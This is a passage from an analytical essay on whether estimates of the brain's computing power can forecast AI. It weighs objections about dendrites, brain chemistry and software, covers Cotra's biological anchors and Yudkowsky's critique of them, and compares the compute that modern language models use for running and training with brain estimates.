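Yudkowsky mocked the claim that early neural networks had the same architecture as the human brain. He wrote that their architecture was at most an earthworm's, and that even this comparison was wrong given the complexity of real neurons. Yet he counted each synaptic signal as roughly one arithmetic operation when he compared the brain with computers, and cited Moravec. He acknowledged that neurons have built-in support for tasks such as recognizing patterns, which might take an enormous amount of computation to simulate.

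Objections about dendrites and chemistry barely affected this plan, but the lack of a theory of the mind was a weakness. Yudkowsky thought intelligence consisted of many interdependent systems, and that somebody would have to understand and design each one. He said self-improvement would result from building such an AI and could not be a shortcut to building one. He rejected the idea that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would be enough. Today's AI is much closer to the approach he rejected than to his design, and he later called everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete.

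### Critics who left this route open

Ray said that people confused three achievements: machines with computing power equal to the brain's, machines that perform as well as a person, and machines that compute like a person. He was confident only about the computing power.

His doubts about performance concerned chip and software design, not neurons. He wrote that chips gained power by packing in more components, and that their designs were not becoming more complex at the same rate. The largest programs already had tens of millions of lines, and engineers were struggling with failing space probes and faulty processors. He saw no evidence that anyone could ever design intelligent software.

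Ray proposed letting programs evolve instead, in a network of "wildlife reserves" running on computers' idle time. Digital organisms would compete there without goals set by humans, and people would then look for useful ones, as their ancestors had found rice and chickens. The digital organisms of the time contained at most a few thousand bits of genetic information. Ray admitted that digital evolution might be ten orders of magnitude weaker than biological evolution.

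Ray's objection about software assumed that people would have to write it, but training avoids most of that work. A few thousand lines of code can define and train a large language model, which consists mainly of billions of numbers that no programmer chose. Ray was right that an automatic search could find what engineers could not design, though the search used backpropagation and had a very definite target. He was only partly right that digital intelligence would be alien. A language model's internal workings are quite unlike a brain's, but after training on human writing it can hold a conversation that sounds human.

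Thagard expected computers to be highly intelligent in special areas, such as chess, but doubted that they would have all the mental abilities of humans. Language models are already far more general than the chess computer he had in mind.

The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) took a similar view of machine consciousness in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* They built detailed simulations of the cortex themselves, but they did not expect such models to lead to a conscious machine within a few decades, since nobody had a working model of even a worm. They found it more plausible to start with a simplified version of a mammal's brain architecture and let it evolve.

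Tononi and Koch proposed a test in which a machine looks at a picture and explains what is going on. Their example was a film still of a man with a gun, another man with raised arms, and shelves of bottles. They thought a conscious machine should recognize a liquor-store robbery, but a program would miss it unless somebody had explicitly written in the connection. Systems trained on pictures and text can now describe such scenes even though nobody wrote in the connection. This ability doesn't make them conscious, and in 2015 Tononi and Koch argued that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it behaved exactly like a person.

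### Which objections apply to which forecasts

The main objections have very different effects on brain emulation, on dates based on brain-equivalent hardware, and on AI that people design or train from scratch:

| Objection | Brain emulation | A date based on brain-equivalent hardware | AI designed or trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendrites compute | Serious, since the copy needs the dendrites or a good substitute | Delays the date if the forecaster counted synapses | No direct effect |
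| Brain chemistry matters | Serious, since modellers lack the measurements | Usually a short delay | No direct effect |
| The neural code is unknown | Partial, since modellers need to know which features of spikes matter but not what they mean | No effect on the hardware | No direct effect |
| There is no theory of the mind | Disputed | No effect on the hardware, but there may be no program to run on it | Serious for AI that people design part by part, much weaker for AI that learns |
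| Software does not improve as fast as hardware | Minor, since the program comes from the brain | Makes the hardware date a poor guide to when AI will arrive | Serious for handwritten programs, weaker for AI that learns |

The middle column matters most for the forecasts of Moravec, Bostrom and Vinge. Doubts about neurons can change the dates they gave for hardware, but do not help decide whether software would keep pace with it, as Moravec thought, or come later, as Vinge thought.

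The complexity of dendrites indirectly affects forecasts of AI built from scratch. The brain shows that some amount of computation is enough for human intelligence, and finding that neurons are more complicated raises the estimate of that amount. If the brain uses 10¹⁴ operations per second, someone with a computer that fast can be fairly sure that a suitable program exists, even without knowing how to write it. If the brain uses 10²¹, they can be much less sure, but the same computer might still be fast enough, because another design might need far fewer operations.

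### The brain as a yardstick after 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the brain to forecast AI that nobody would build by copying one. She started from the computation needed to train an AI, and asked when somebody would be able to afford it. If training takes R operations, the largest training run so far used C, and the effective amount available grows g-fold each year, the wait is

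log(R/C) ÷ log(g) years.

She got C and g from the trends, but nobody knew R, so she took a weighted average of several guesses, called biological anchors. Some were based on training an artificial network with about the brain's computing power on tasks where it takes seconds, days or years to find out whether a decision was right. One used the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. The highest used all the computation performed by animals' nervous systems throughout evolution, most of it in tiny worms.

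Ajeya Cotra estimated the chance of AI that would transform the world at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052, and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked this method in an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec in 1988. One character points out that Moravec counted the computation needed to run an AI but not to train it. A program that runs at 10¹⁶ operations per second might need about 10³³ operations to train, as many as it would perform in three billion years. Yudkowsky accepted this correction but thought the deeper mistake was to use the brain's computing power as a guide at all.

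Yudkowsky compared forecasting AI from the brain's computation with forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy differently from brains, and Yudkowsky argued that AIs will use computation differently too. The comparison of watts looks silly only because people know how the body gets energy from food but not how the brain turns computation into thought.

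This is a strong argument against using the brain to predict a specific date, and it applies equally to critics of the forecasts. If the brain's operations do not convert into an AI's, counting them more carefully, with dendrites included, does not improve the forecast. The argument is weaker against using the brain to set limits on the date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful for setting such limits.

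Several readers also thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec. Yudkowsky said Moravec had predicted human-level AI for about 2010, but Paul Christiano pointed out that *Mind Children* gave that date for a $10 million supercomputer of the required power, and 2030 for a personal computer. Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, defended forecasting from hardware. He argued that computing power was the biggest source of change because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of AI researchers had grown by only a few orders of magnitude.

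Christiano found some evidence in chess by comparing the program that won the 1995 world computer championship with a modern one. With modern software, someone could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of that power more than a thousandfold. By this measure, hardware had contributed more. But software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old program could not make good use of the extra power. Moravec was therefore right that better hardware makes better programs possible, but a 2015 computer running 1995 software would still have played like a program from the 1990s.

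In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that Cotra had been right about the importance of computing power but that her forecast of transformative AI in the 2050s was no longer plausible. Her main error was to underestimate the growth of effective computation, which rose 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold she had allowed for. She had assumed that methods would improve more slowly for transformative AI than for image recognition, where a study found that better methods had cut the computation needed for a fixed level of performance 44-fold in seven years. Instead, better methods tripled the value of each operation every year, and rising investment and cheaper chips added to the growth.

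Suppose that the required training run was a trillion times larger than the largest of 2020. If the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year, reaching that size would take almost 22 years, until about 2042. At 10.7-fold a year, it would take less than 12 years, until about 2032. A thousandfold error in the size of the required run would change the date by five years at the slower rate and three at the faster. The forecast therefore depended more on the speed of progress than on the biology, as the older hardware forecasts did.

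In his criticism, Yudkowsky had expected researchers to find a fundamentally new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thought that no such approach had appeared, but that Yudkowsky was basically right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did.

### The computing budgets of present-day AI

The evaluation group METR tracks how well trained neural networks handle software and similar tasks by measuring how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI can complete half the time. Earlier in 2026, Alexander described this length as close to a day for the best models. In November, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

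These models need surprisingly little computation to run. A language model performs about two operations for each of the numbers, or parameters, it uses to produce a fragment of a word. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. At ten fragments a second, faster than most people read, it needed about 3.5 × 10¹² operations per second. DeepSeek-V3, a much more capable Chinese model from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each fragment, so it can produce fifty a second with about the same amount of computation.

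That is less than a twentieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain and several thousand times less than Kurzweil's. The companies behind the best models of 2026 don't publish how large those models are, but even a model that needed a hundred times as much computation would be well within Carlsmith's range for the brain. Vinge was therefore probably wrong that human-level software would need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain, at least for one copy of a program working with text. Many copies can work together on a hard problem, which takes more computation in total.

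Training takes far more computation. A fair comparison is with the operations a brain would perform while it learns, say over thirty years, or about a billion seconds:

| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Operations in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Bostrom's upper figure | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
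| A seven-layer network for each neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10³⁰ |

Alexander puts GPT-3's training at about 10²³ operations, the same as Moravec's estimate for a brain over thirty years. The computation used in the largest training runs has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. Six years at that rate would bring it to about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than Bostrom's upper figure. That would still be only a ten-thousandth of the total for a brain with each neuron replaced by a seven-layer network.

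Engineers did not have to match the most demanding estimates of what neurons do, model brain chemistry, solve the neural code or develop a theory of the mind before machines could do difficult intellectual work. This is strong evidence that these objections do not rule out machine intelligence in general, and Ray and Thagard had been careful not to claim that they did.

The success of these models is much weaker evidence about the brain. A language model that writes a good program doesn't show how much computation a programmer's brain performs, just as Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov didn't show how much his brain performed. Dendrites may still do as much computing as the neuroscientists who study them suspect. Language models also don't supply the missing measurements of receptors and ion channels that an emulation would need, so Kurzweil's hope of living on as software is little closer.

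Even the close match between GPT-3's training and Moravec's estimate is probably partly luck. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion word fragments, roughly a thousand times as many words as a person hears and reads in thirty years, but did far less computation on each one than a brain would by Moravec's estimate. The total amounts of computation were about equal even though GPT-3 and a brain learn very differently, much as Yudkowsky's comparison with 20 watts would suggest.
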